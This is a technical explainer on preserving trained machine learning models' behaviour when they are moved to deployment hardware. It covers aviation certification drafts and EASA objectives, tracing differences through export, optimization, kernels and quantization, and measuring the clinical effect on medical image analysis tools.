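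In the design V, the company specifies and trains the reference model, then verifies that it is accurate, stable and robust enough. In the implementation V, the company builds the deployed model for the aircraft's computer and verifies that it reproduces the reference model correctly. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, set out this division. (Other authors draw the W differently. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe one V for the system and another for data and learning, so it is worth checking what a company means by the term.)

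The implementation V is meant to achieve semantics preservation, meaning that the deployed model keeps the properties the company verified in the reference model. In conventional avionics, a company has to verify its software on the target computer or justify using results from another computer. If the company can demonstrate semantics preservation, it doesn't have to repeat all the checks of the design V on the aircraft's computer.

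### The machine learning model description

A document called the machine learning model description connects the two Vs. It specifies every operation in the trained network, the weights, and how data flows from one operation to the next. It leaves out things that matter only in training, such as the learning rate. The engineers who implement the model work from this description, not the training code, so any ambiguity in it can make the model in the aircraft differ from the trained one.

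Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, found such an ambiguity in max pooling, a common operation that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. When the windows don't fit the image exactly, the software pads the edges. With the "same" setting, the deep learning library Keras pads only the right and bottom, while PyTorch pads opposite sides equally.

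A single row of five pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the values are 3, 9, 2, 4 and 7, and each window covers two pixels:

Keras: (3, 9), (2, 4), (7, padding) → 9, 4, 7

PyTorch, with one pixel of padding at each end: (padding, 3), (9, 2), (4, 7) → 3, 9, 7

Both libraries return three numbers, but two of them differ between the libraries by 5 or more. Rounding doesn't cause the difference, so more precise arithmetic wouldn't fix it. Two competent engineers could build different models from the description "max pooling with padding" alone.

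A description can also be correct but too general. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations | Number format, rounding and everything below |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result doesn't fit in it | The order of addition, and approximations of functions such as exponentials |
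| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations | How the compiler and processor carry out each operation |
| SL3 | How the operations map onto the hardware, including rounding | Nothing, if the platform follows the description exactly |

At SL3 the outputs should be bitwise identical. Each step up the scale reduces the difference the company has to tolerate, but ties the model more closely to particular hardware and takes more work.

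Many companies will want to use ONNX, a popular file format for moving networks between libraries, as their model description. Valot and colleagues used it, but they judge that it falls short of SL1. An ONNX file records the number format, but the ONNX specification doesn't define what should happen when a result is too large for that format. They also always had to adjust the exported file before their code generators could use it. Gauffriau and colleagues preferred a less common format, NNEF, because its definitions are more complete. An assessor who receives an ONNX file as the model description should therefore ask where the company has recorded the missing details, and who checked any changes to the file after export.

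### How much has to survive the move

Aviation engineers don't all mean the same thing by semantics preservation. Gauffriau and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the aircraft's computer should exactly reproduce the model's execution in the training software. Valot and colleagues, two years later, ask for something weaker. Let M be a measure of error against the correct answers on a test set, and R the largest error that the designer will accept. Their condition is:

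if M(reference model) ≤ R, then M(deployed model) ≤ R

This must be true for every measure the company used to verify the reference model. Suppose a model estimates an aircraft's weight, and its average error may not exceed 2%. If the error is 1.5% on the server and 1.8% on the aircraft, the property still holds, even though every output may have changed slightly.

The weaker definition is more practical, since requiring bitwise identity would rule out many embedded computers. But its value depends on which properties the company chooses to measure. If the company measures only accuracy, the two platforms can still produce different decisions on individual inputs, as with the head scans earlier. A company that cares about these differences has to make decision agreement one of the properties to preserve.

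Valot and colleagues also turn the limits on error into a numerical tolerance between the two models, using a calculation described in a later section. They tried the approach on two neural networks for helicopters, one that estimates weight and one that estimates loads on the aircraft. Both kept their required properties when run as generated 32-bit code on an embedded processor. This suggests that the approach is workable, but only for an easy case, because both networks estimate quantities rather than pick a class, and the processor was a conventional one, not a GPU.

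### EASA's objectives for implementation

While ED-324 remains a draft, the most useful public text is a concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. Issue 02, from March 2024, contains numbered objectives for companies that want approval for machine learning. The paper is guidance and not law, though EASA can refer to it in the terms of an individual certification project. Several of its objectives bear directly on the move to the aircraft's computer:

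- Record the requirements for conversion and optimization, including the tolerances for comparing the outputs of the two models (IMP-01).
- Identify every change to the model after training, check its effect on behaviour and performance, and identify the tools and hardware needed to make it (IMP-04).
- Verify that these changes have not adversely altered the model's defined properties (IMP-06).
- Identify the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the deployed model, and assess their possible effects (IMP-07).
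- Measure the deployed model's performance on the test data and explain any divergence from the earlier results (IMP-08).

IMP-07 is unusually relevant to cross-platform consistency, and EASA gives mathematical libraries as an example of a difference to analyse. The objective does not apply if the company completely verifies the model's properties on the target platform. This exception is sensible because direct evidence from the aircraft's computer is better than an argument that another computer resembles it.

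EASA is less clear about optimization. It allows changes at this stage only if they don't affect the model's behaviour, and any others must go back to the learning process for verification. Yet its list of allowable changes includes the choice of arithmetic, which nearly always alters the outputs. EASA resolves this by judging the effect within the tolerances set under IMP-01, but it gives no figure for them. A company with a loose tolerance could therefore treat a conversion to numbers with fewer bits as a minor optimization, while a company with a strict one would have to reopen its verification.

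Valot and colleagues point out that a test set chosen to represent normal operation might not be suitable for finding implementation errors. For example, a thousand ordinary runway images might never produce a number too large for an 8-bit format, but a tester looking for overflow could construct an image that does.

EASA also concedes that existing aviation guidance on hardware doesn't account for some features of GPUs, including "non-deterministic pipelining", and that GPUs will need their own guidance. A company that puts a GPU in an aircraft can't satisfy this part of the paper just by following the established hardware process.

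These objectives may change. In June 2026, EASA opened for comment a proposed Issue 03 that would add advanced automation and more kinds of AI (EASA, 2026). EASA is developing its formal rules separately. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments as of September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

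The US Federal Aviation Administration works in the opposite order, agreeing on evidence with individual applicants first and expecting broader standards to follow, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. One early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose a level D function, where the pilot makes the decision. An American applicant may therefore have to negotiate what counts as adequate evidence of a faithful implementation, and competitors may not be able to look up what the agency accepted.

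### Comparing the three sectors

Aviation's draft standard makes preserving the trained model a separate objective, while the other sectors mostly cover it through more general duties.

| Sector | Main route to evidence about the target computer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Validate a representative product, cover the stated hardware configurations, and control third-party software | Binding law in the US and EU, plus the voluntary IEC 62304 |
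| Road vehicles | Analyse differences in the test environment, test on the target, establish confidence in tools, and argue the safety case | Voluntary standards, plus a UN regulation not yet in force |
| Aircraft | Describe the model unambiguously, then show that the implementation preserves its properties | ED-324 in draft, EASA's concept paper as non-binding guidance |

The contrast between the road vehicle and aircraft standards is real but easy to exaggerate. ISO 26262 includes back-to-back comparison, which tests whether code reproduces a model, although the standard treats this as a method rather than a goal. In aviation, EASA asks for the same general measures as other fields, including configuration control, established software processes and tests on the target platform. A company that verifies everything on that platform can skip the analysis of platform differences, and its evidence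 would then look much like a careful car maker's.

Under the aviation drafts, a company has to write down the model description, the list of properties and the tolerance, so an assessor can ask for each and see if one is missing. In a road or medical file, the assessor may have to notice that the test results came from another computer and work out which general duty that breaches. Car makers and medical device companies can still produce the aviation documents, even though they don't have to.

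Aviation has the most explicit requirements but the narrowest scope. ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, covers failures that can kill people, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian. ED-324, the aircraft standard, covers failures only up to the "major" category, so a manufacturer could not rely on it to get approval for an aircraft function whose failure could be as deadly.

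## Finding where a deployment chain introduces differences

Suppose the head-scan model gives one scan a score of 0.62 for bleeding on the research server and 0.48 on the hospital workstation. With a threshold of 0.5, the workstation misses a bleed that the server catches. The gap is far too big to come from ordinary 32-bit rounding, but the two scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

When the company moved the model to the workstation, it changed the software that reads the image, exported and optimized the network, switched to different kernels and began storing numbers in fewer bits. These steps form the deployment chain, and the company can test each one separately.

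Some steps in the deployment chain only change rounding, while others can introduce conversion faults, where the deployed model no longer performs the same calculation, for instance because a tool has changed the padding. Rounding differences are usually tiny and hard to avoid, whereas faults can cause large differences but are fixable. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models, and attributes about 19% to floating-point precision alone and the rest to mistakes in the software. Because these are errors that somebody noticed and reported, harmless rounding is surely more common than that figure suggests.

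### Reading and resizing the image

The first differences can arise before the model runs. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, compares four common packages for decoding images and finds that they produce different pixel values from the same file. It also tests up to 11 ways of resizing.

The choice of resizing method can matter a lot for small findings. Suppose the software shrinks a row of four pixels, with values 10, 20, 90 and 40, to two pixels. One method averages each pair and gives 15 and 65. Another keeps the first pixel of each pair and gives 10 and 90. The model could therefore receive quite different pixel values for a bleed only a few pixels wide.

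To isolate the image handling, an engineer saves the array of numbers that enters the model on each machine and compares the two. The engineer then feeds the server's array to the model on the workstation. If the two machines' scores now match, the cause lies in the image handling, not the network.

### Exporting the model

An exporter translates each operation from the training framework into an exchange format such as ONNX and copies the weights. A second tool often converts that file for the product's software. The weights should be unchanged unless someone has chosen to store them with fewer bits.

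Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness*, built a tool called DeltaNN to test this step along with changes of compiler and device. Louloudakis's University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (2025), gives later results. The team took three well-known image classifiers, each available in four frameworks, converted every version to the other three frameworks, and compared the top label on 5,500 images.

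Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed and another 15 ran but changed the labels on 2.7% to 100% of the images. In 11 of those 15, the label changed on about a third of the images or more. By contrast, moving a model between four GPUs, from a server card to a mobile chip, changed no labels in 5,500 images. The true rate of label changes on similar images could still be as high as about 1 in 1,800, so this result doesn't prove that the devices are interchangeable.

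Louloudakis then wrote a second tool, FetaFix, which compares the original and converted models, repairs one suspicious part at a time and keeps a repair if it makes the models' labels agree more often. It fully repaired 12 of the 15 faulty conversions. These repairs are good evidence about the causes, because a repair that removes the disagreement has probably changed the part responsible.

In five cases, the labels differed because the team had prepared the images with the new framework's standard settings, not because conversion had damaged the network. The labels agreed once the team used the original model's settings. In one of these cases, they had differed on 83% of images. DeltaNN's largest figures therefore overstate how often converters damage a model, although the wrong image settings would also give a hospital wrong answers.

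Other faults were inside the converted model. The team changed a model's input size from 224 × 224 pixels to 299 × 299, and the converter accepted this without a warning. About 37% of the labels changed. Converters also sometimes insert a step that reorders the image's dimensions. If height and width are both 224, swapping them by mistake leaves the array's shape unchanged, so no error appears, but the model receives an image turned on its side.

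Differences were harder to diagnose when the classifier InceptionV3 was converted from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for small devices. The conversion changed about 4% of the labels, including one from cottontail rabbit to llama, although the weights had shifted by only 0.0003 on average and 0.011 at most. The team compared the outputs of each layer for two images. The average difference stayed below about 0.06 for the image that kept its label, but rose to about 0.13 in the later layers for the image whose label changed. Restoring the original weights removed the whole difference.

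In 2023 the team suspected that the converter had copied the weights incorrectly. According to the thesis, the converter had instead quantized the model by default without notifying the user, and a later conversion to ONNX had mishandled the result. An engineer unaware of this could mistakenly assure an assessor that the model had not been quantized. *Scalpel* (2025) reports similar problems in deep learning frameworks made for cars, where mismatched parameters after conversion led to outputs that were inconsistent or were not valid numbers.

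A difference between two model files isn't always a fault. FetaFix flagged 755 differences, and only 462 of the repairs improved agreement. Many of the others were two ways of writing the same calculation. For example, the converter had split one normalization step into a multiplication and an addition.

The comparison also has to start from the same weights. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effects of Computational Parameter Changes to Image Recognition Systems*, reported that labels differed by up to 57% between frameworks. But each framework's developers had trained their own version of the model, so this figure doesn't measure the platform's effect.

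An engineer can test the export step alone by running the exported file on the original server in 32-bit arithmetic, with optimization switched off and the saved array as input. The export is then the likely source of any difference much larger than rounding error.

### Optimizing the network

Before running the network, the product's software usually rewrites it to make it faster. A common method is operator fusion, which merges several operations into one. For example, many image models multiply the input x by weights w and then normalize the result:

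y = γ(w·x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ, σ, γ and β are fixed numbers from training. An optimizer can fold them into new weights and a new constant, so that the second step disappears:

y = w′·x + b′, where w′ = γw/σ and b′ = β − γμ/σ

The two forms are equal in exact arithmetic. On a real machine they differ slightly because the optimizer has to round the new weights.

The compiler may also use a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that calculates a × b + c and rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and calculates 1.234 × 1.234 − 1.522. The exact product is 1.522756. With separate instructions, the computer rounds this to 1.523 and gets 0.001. With the fused instruction, it subtracts before rounding and gets 0.000756, the exact answer. A chip that uses the fused instruction can therefore be more accurate than the reference and still disagree with it.

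DeltaNN tested three levels of optimization in the compiler Apache TVM. The highest included "fast math", which lets the compiler break the IEEE 754 rules for speed. None of the levels changed a top label. This is reassuring about ordinary images, but a company should still rebuild its own model with optimization off and check whether the difference in results shrinks. If it does, the company can switch the optimizations back on one at a time to find the cause.

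### Choosing the kernels

Schlögl and colleagues give the clearest account of how kernels cause differences. They tested 75 platforms from Google, Amazon and their own laboratory, 64 with ordinary processors and 11 with GPUs. All ran the same version of TensorFlow in identical software containers. They grouped the platforms whose outputs were bitwise identical, then looked for what the platforms in each group had in common.

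On CPUs, the main cause of the differences was the width of the SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A processor that handles eight 32-bit numbers at a time sums a long list in a different order from one that handles 16, and rounding can then make the totals differ. Nine generations of two-core Intel and AMD processors fell into five groups by their results, and these groups matched the processors' SIMD features.

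The number of cores also affected the outputs. When more cores share the work, each core's share can become too small for the widest instructions. With 16 or more cores, the five groups became three. The same processor could therefore give different outputs if a hospital's IT department changed the number of cores the model runs on.

On GPUs, the cause was the choice of algorithm for convolutions, the operations that account for most of the computation in these image models. The library can multiply large matrices directly, or it can transform the numbers first to reduce the number of multiplications, but the transformations add their own rounding errors. Just before processing the first image, TensorFlow times each available algorithm and picks the fastest, a process called autotuning.

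Two NVIDIA GPUs, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, used the same algorithm for each of the first 15 convolutions. They used different algorithms for the 16th, but these happened to give identical results. The outputs differed only at the last three convolutions, where only one of the GPUs used a transformation.

Autotuning can also cause results to vary on a single machine. TensorFlow times each algorithm only once and selects the fastest, so other activity on the computer can change the selection. In 33 sessions on one NVIDIA P100, with the same model and image, the GPU used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. Because TensorFlow selects the algorithms at the start of a session, a company has to restart the program between test runs to detect this variation.

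The 75 platforms probably show less variety than real installations do, because Schlögl and colleagues kept the TensorFlow version, drivers and compiler settings the same and didn't switch on the optimizer that would have rewritten the network for each machine.

Kernels can also contain bugs, which may affect one device much more than another. Louloudakis planted faults in the GPU code of seven classifiers, for instance by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and ran each faulty version on four GPUs. Some gave different labels on up to 90% of images when moved from one GPU to another. A bug that is harmless on the server could therefore be serious on the workstation.

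### Fewer bits, larger batches and more processors

A model with 32-bit weights doesn't necessarily multiply in 32 bits. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) describes an example in AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction program. Where the program sets no precision for a 32-bit matrix multiplication, each type of chip uses its own default. Google's AI chips (TPUs) keep about two decimal digits of each number they multiply, NVIDIA's GPUs about three, and ordinary processors about seven. An engineer who checks only the number format in the model file would miss this difference.

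Quantization normally causes larger differences still. In a simple version, the software divides each weight w by a step size s and rounds to a whole number. The error is at most half a step:

|w − s × round(w/s)| ≤ s/2

If the weights run from −1 to 1 and the integers from −127 to 127, the step is about 0.0079 and the rounding error is up to 0.0039. For a weight close to 1, that error is more than 100,000 times the largest rounding error in the 32-bit format. Adding quantization late in the comparison makes sense because its errors would hide most of the smaller differences.

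The batch size, which is the number of images the software processes together, can also change the result for each image, because a library may choose a different kernel for 32 scans than for one. The company may well have tested in large batches to save time, while the hospital sends scans one by one. Wang and colleagues note that splitting the model across several processors also changes the order of calculation. To check for both effects, an engineer can run the same scan alone and in a batch, and then on one processor and on several.

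### Telling rounding from a fault

The outputs of the individual layers are usually more informative than the final score. For each layer, an engineer can divide the largest difference between the two versions by the largest value in the reference. The invented figures below illustrate four causes.

| Compared after | Rounding only | Wrong padding in layer 20 | 8-bit weights | Wrong pixel scaling |
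|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Layer 19 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Layer 20 | 0.000002 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Last layer | 0.000003 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.7 |

Rounding differences between platforms start tiny and stay small. A fault in one layer makes the difference jump at that layer. Quantization produces a moderate difference from the beginning, and an error in preparing the image is visible before the network runs.

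Schlögl and colleagues recorded the outputs of all 60 layers of one model and found differences between platforms from the first convolution onwards. The gap didn't grow steadily, and it often shrank after a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. At one later convolution, some platforms that had disagreed gave identical outputs again. A small rise at one layer is therefore weak evidence of a fault, while a jump of several orders of magnitude that persists in later layers is much stronger evidence.

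Loosening the tolerance is a quicker test. If rounding explains most failures, most should disappear when the allowance becomes 1,000 times larger. Li tried this on 19 models, comparing an ordinary processor with a GPU and with a version that PyTorch's compiler had optimized. The headline result is that 484 of 672 checks passed, or 72%. But these were really 168 checks repeated at four tolerances:

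| Fixed allowance | Passed, out of 168 |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 |
| 0.00001 | 120 |
| 0.0001 | 120 |
| 0.001 | 124 |

Even at the loosest setting, 44 checks failed, which suggests that small numerical differences were not the main cause of failure, although Li concludes that they were. Some of these 44 failures may have been crashes, because Li's published script counts a run that stops with an error as a failure, and Li lists incomplete support for some operations among the main causes.

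The 72% figure means that more than a quarter of these comparisons needed investigation. It doesn't mean that decisions changed on 28% of images or that any two platforms agree 72% of the time.

### Separating the platform from recompilation and chance

Pazienza's AlphaFold 3 study has a more careful baseline for measuring the effect of changing platforms. For each protein, AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures from random numbers and ranks them. A setting called the seed fixes the random numbers, so the same seed should give the same answer. Pazienza ran it on 60 proteins, each with a small molecule attached, using five seeds on several kinds of chip. He also recompiled the program on the same chip and repeated the runs to see how much the results changed without a new platform.

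| What changed | A different candidate ranked first | Top candidate switched between correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Recompilation on either of two TPUs | 0% | 0% |
| Recompilation on an NVIDIA L4 GPU | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| One TPU generation to the next | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| Newer TPU to the L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| New seed, newer TPU | Not comparable | 9.7% |

Recompiling on the L4 accounts for about 7 points of the 20.7%, leaving about 13. If Pazienza had run each chip only once, he might have attributed the full 20.7% to the platform. Changing the platform switched answers between correct and incorrect more often than recompiling on the L4 did, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A new seed changed correctness almost three times as often as a new platform did, but users know that a new seed may change the answer and may not expect this from a new chip.

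The study also shows how to narrow down the cause of a difference. Preparing the inputs on four families of host processor gave identical results in all 26,550 comparisons, so input preparation didn't cause the differences. Switching off autotuning removed the differences between compilations on the L4. Forcing deterministic operations also made the L4's results repeatable, but 21.0% of its predictions still differed from the newer TPU's.

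Pazienza then recorded the network's intermediate outputs. These already differed between platforms before the main stack of 48 blocks, so the cause had to be earlier. He could not identify the exact operation.

These rates are probably much higher than for a typical image classifier, because AlphaFold 3's top candidates are often nearly tied. The median gap between the top two scores is 0.0012. Between the two TPUs, the first-ranked candidate changed in 38.3% of the predictions with the smallest gaps and in 6.7% of those with the largest.

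### A diagnostic procedure

An engineer can combine these checks by starting with the reference model and changing one component at a time:

1. Save the input array, weights, settings and layer outputs from the reference model.
2. Restart and recompile the reference several times, to learn how much it varies by itself.
3. Run the exported model on the same server with the saved input, in 32-bit arithmetic and without optimization.
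4. Switch on the optimizations.
5. Move to the product's processor, keeping the saved input and the 32-bit format.
6. Reduce the precision, then use the product's batch size and number of processors.
7. Replace the saved input with the product's own image handling.
8. At the step where the gap jumps, compare the layer outputs and find the first layer where the gap grows sharply.
9. Feed that layer the same input in both versions. If its outputs still differ, restore its original weights or settings and check whether the difference disappears.

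Recording the layer outputs can change the result, because it may prevent the optimizer from merging layers. Schlögl and colleagues checked that their recording hadn't done this. If the layers no longer correspond one to one after optimization, the engineer has to compare outputs at points that exist in both versions.

Changing only one component at a time can miss a cause that involves two. When Pazienza ran the main part of AlphaFold 3 in 32-bit format, the newer TPU and the L4 still disagreed on 20.0% of predictions. When he raised only the precision of the multiplications, they disagreed on 20.7%. With both changes, they disagreed on 0.3%. If no single change removes the disagreement, the next step is to test changes in pairs.

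For the head scan that scored 0.62 on the server and 0.48 on the workstation, the record might look like this:

| Version | Score for bleeding |
|---|---|
| Reference model on the server | 0.620000 |
| Reference model after a restart | 0.620000 |
| Exported model on the server | 0.620001 |
| With optimization | 0.620001 |
| On the workstation, in 32 bits | 0.619998 |
| On the workstation, in 16 bits | 0.618900 |
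| With the workstation's own image handling | 0.480000 |

Nearly all of the gap in the score came from how the workstation read and resized the scan. The new chip and the 16-bit format together changed the score by only about 0.001. The engineer should compare the two input arrays first, then correct the resizing and repeat the test on other scans.

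## Measuring the effect on medical image analysis

After engineers trace a numerical difference to its source, the company still has to find out whether the difference changes anything a doctor would act on. The right measure depends on the product's output. A classifier gives a yes or no, a segmentation tool outlines an organ or a lesion, and a biomarker tool gives a number, such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

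### Choosing a measure for each task

For a classifier, the company should count flips separately in each direction. Suppose the head-scan model classifies 2,000 scans, 200 of which show a bleed. It detects 180 bleeds on the server and 180 on the workstation, so its sensitivity is 90% on both. But on the workstation it detects four bleeds that it missed on the server and misses four that it detected there, and those four new misses could lead to deaths.

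For segmentation, the usual measure is the Dice score, which compares two outlines by counting their voxels (three-dimensional pixels):

Dice = 2 × voxels in both outlines / (voxels in one + voxels in the other)

The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The same difference lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one. If two outlines of a nodule contain 100 voxels each and share all but 10, the score is 0.90. If two outlines of a liver contain 100,000 voxels each and share all but 10, it is 0.9999. In both cases the two outlines have the same volume, so a company should report overlap and volume separately.

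Dice does limit how much the volume can change. The shared part can't be larger than the smaller outline, so:

smaller volume / larger volume ≥ Dice / (2 − Dice)

A Dice score of 0.99 means the smaller volume is at most 2% below the larger one, while a score of 0.92 allows a gap of nearly 15%.

For a biomarker, the company should count the patients whose measurements cross a decision threshold when the computing platform changes. Suppose a hospital refers patients whose left hippocampus measures less than 3.50 cm³, and a new workstation measures every hippocampus 0.01 cm³ smaller than the server did. The difference is only about 0.3%, but every patient who measured between 3.50 and 3.51 cm³ on the server now qualifies for referral. If 40 of 10,000 patients are in that range, the hospital will refer all 40 because of the new workstation.

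### Medical models split across several GPUs

The study by Wang and colleagues, in which a model's identification of an image changed from an abdominal CT to a chest X-ray, covers far more than that one image and has a paired design. The researchers first ran each model on a single device with software from Hugging Face, whose tools many researchers use to evaluate models. They then ran it across two or four GPUs with one of four frameworks for serving models quickly, keeping the weights, the input and the rule that turns scores into an answer the same.

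| Input | Models | Data | Frameworks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text questions | HuatuoGPT2-7B | MedQA | DeepSpeed | 25.5% |
| Unaltered text questions | HuatuoGPT2-7B | webMedQA | DeepSpeed | 45.8% |
| Text with hidden characters added | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B, HuatuoGPT2-7B, Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA, PubMedQA | DeepSpeed, vLLM | 43% to 100% |
| Altered images, single-modality models | ResNet-18, RCLIP | ROCO | DeepSpeed, FSDP | 21% to 43% |
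| Altered images with a question | BLIP2-OPT-2.7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B | VQA-RAD | DeepSpeed, FSDP, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM | 32% to 98% |

Only the first two rows measure how often disagreement arises naturally, and they involve no images. HuatuoGPT2-7B is a medical language model, and MedQA is a collection of medical exam questions. The model's output differed on 24.85% of the questions in the US part and 25.80% in the Chinese part. A language model writes one word at a time, so one early difference can change all the text after it. The paper doesn't report how many answers went from right to wrong, so these rates don't show that a quarter of diagnoses would change.

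For the image tests, the researchers used an algorithm to search for a small change to each image that would make the distributed version give a wrong answer while the single device still gave the right one. No pixel value could change by more than 0.03. A rate of 0.27 for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, means that the search succeeded on 27% of images. Ordinary hospital scans would probably produce far fewer disagreements, but the test is still useful for finding models that are easy to push into disagreement and for judging what an attacker could do.

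The study lacks several controls, most importantly a repeat run on one platform, like the baseline in Pazienza's AlphaFold 3 study. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 25% comes from the new platform. Wang and colleagues also give no disagreement rate for unaltered images, which would have been the most relevant figure for a hospital and fairly easy to obtain. And because the framework and the number of GPUs changed together, it's impossible to separate their effects.

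Wang and colleagues also tried a repair. They recorded every layer's output on both set-ups and looked for layers where the gap between the outputs jumped well above its largest earlier value. They then ran only the top 5% of layers by this measure in higher precision, such as 32-bit. The success rate of the image test fell from 0.56 to 0.21, averaged over 16 combinations of model and framework on two GPUs.

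Individual results vary widely around the average. The rate fell almost to zero for ResNet-18 and RCLIP, but only from 0.93 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-VL on vLLM. It is unclear whether the researchers searched for new alterations after the repair. If they only retested the old ones, a new search might find more. The repair looks promising for simple image models, but a company would have to test it on its own product.

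### Estimating the effect with random rounding

A company can't buy every computer that a hospital might own. Monte Carlo arithmetic estimates how sensitive a program is to rounding by adding a tiny random error to its calculations and running the whole analysis several times on one machine. Each result x becomes:

round(x + 2^(e − t) × ξ)

Here e is the exponent that gives the size of x, t is the number of binary digits the format keeps (24 in 32-bit arithmetic, counting the implicit leading digit), and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½.

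Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and a sum comes to 2.3456. Ordinary rounding always gives 2.346. If the computer adds random noise of up to 0.0005 in either direction before rounding, it gives 2.346 about 60% of the time and 2.345 about 40%. After millions of such steps, rounding is unlikely to have affected the digits that still agree between runs.

The method simulates only rounding, so it can't detect wrong padding, a different resizing method or the much coarser errors of quantization. It estimates a typical spread, not a guaranteed limit for a particular chip.

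*Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis* (Gonzalez Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the results of two programs that outline brain regions vary between runs. FreeSurfer, a long-established program, gradually adjusts a template to fit each brain, while FastSurfer uses a neural network. For each of 32 people, the researchers took the lowest Dice score between any two runs. Across all regions, this score averaged 0.99 for FastSurfer and 0.92 for FreeSurfer, and FastSurfer was less variable in 31 of 35 regions. FreeSurfer's runs disagreed along the edges of structures, while FastSurfer's disagreed only at scattered voxels.

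The comparison probably understates FreeSurfer's variability relative to FastSurfer's, because the researchers added noise only to FreeSurfer's library of mathematical functions but to the whole of FastSurfer. However, the noise lengthened a 30-minute FastSurfer analysis to more than two weeks, so they could collect only five runs per person, one of them without noise. Five runs are too few to reveal a rare, large change.

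These results are about inference, the use of a finished model. Training is less stable because it takes many steps that each build on the last, so tiny errors can lead to a different set of weights. In *Uncertain but Useful*, Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025) trained FastSurfer repeatedly with random rounding and compared the outlines from the resulting models. The outlines varied more than FreeSurfer's in every region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Of 33 deeper regions, 12 varied more and three varied less.

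Once a company freezes a model's weights, moving the model to a new workstation exposes patients only to variability in inference. Variability in training matters when the company retrains, because the same data and code can produce a noticeably different reference model. The company can estimate this variability with fairly little computation by training with several random seeds. The regions that varied most across 15 seeds were largely those that varied most under random rounding (rank correlation 0.877).

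Variation as large as FreeSurfer's can affect research findings. In *New preprint (bioRxiv 2026)*, Chatelain (2026) uses brain measurements in Parkinson's disease and introduces a Numerical-Population Variability Ratio to judge how much numerical noise could affect reported differences between groups of people. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues report that Chatelain found numerical noise could turn a positive clinical conclusion negative, or the reverse.

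*Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) makes the method much more practical. It builds random rounding into PyTorch and runs 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou, the tool used for the 2023 FastSurfer results. For FastSurfer, the speedup was about 50 to 60 times, which would cut two weeks of computing to well under a day.

The study also included repeated FastSurfer runs without added noise, a control missing from the distributed deployment study. These runs gave identical outlines, so any disagreement came from the noise. With noise, the lowest Dice score was close to 0.9985, which limits the change in volume to 0.3%. This is better than the 2023 average of 0.99, and the paper doesn't explain why. Verrou gave similar scores in the new experiment, so the choice of tool probably isn't the reason.

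A model's scores can vary more between runs than its final answers do. Fuzzy PyTorch's developers also tested a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. Its accuracy agreed to about six digits between runs, but its class probabilities agreed to only about four. The accuracy didn't reflect this variation because the model's answer is the class with the highest score. A company that finds no flips on its test set should therefore still record how far the scores moved.

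Instability inside a network can also be harmless. *Conservative & Aggressive NaNs Accelerate U-Nets for Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that many of FastSurfer's internal values had no reliable digits. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues found that this noise was confined to the background outside the brain, which a later step masks out. An engineer who compared only the layer outputs might have spent weeks investigating this noise.

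Fuzzy PyTorch runs only on CPUs so far. It also adds no noise to exponentials, logarithms or the operation that picks the highest score, because perturbing them could produce wrong results, so it may understate the variability of models that rely on them.

### Checking a faster version of the same model

FlashSegmentator is a reimplementation of TotalSegmentator, a widely used program that outlines 117 structures on CT scans. It keeps the same weights but compiles the networks, processes image patches in batches and lets the GPU library choose the fastest convolution algorithms. All three changes can alter the order of calculation. In *FlashSegmentator*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs on 73 scans and three types of NVIDIA GPU.

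They scored both programs' outlines against reference outlines and tested whether the scores were equivalent. The new version passed for a structure only if the 90% confidence interval for the average difference in Dice score lay entirely between −0.01 and +0.01. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study has too little data. All 117 structures passed on all three GPUs. On one GPU, the two programs' Dice scores differed by 0.0004 or less for 99% of 5,329 pairs of scan and structure, and the largest difference was 0.026.

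The test could also detect a real loss of accuracy. TotalSegmentator's faster modes, which use coarser images, lowered the average Dice score by 0.116 and 0.241.

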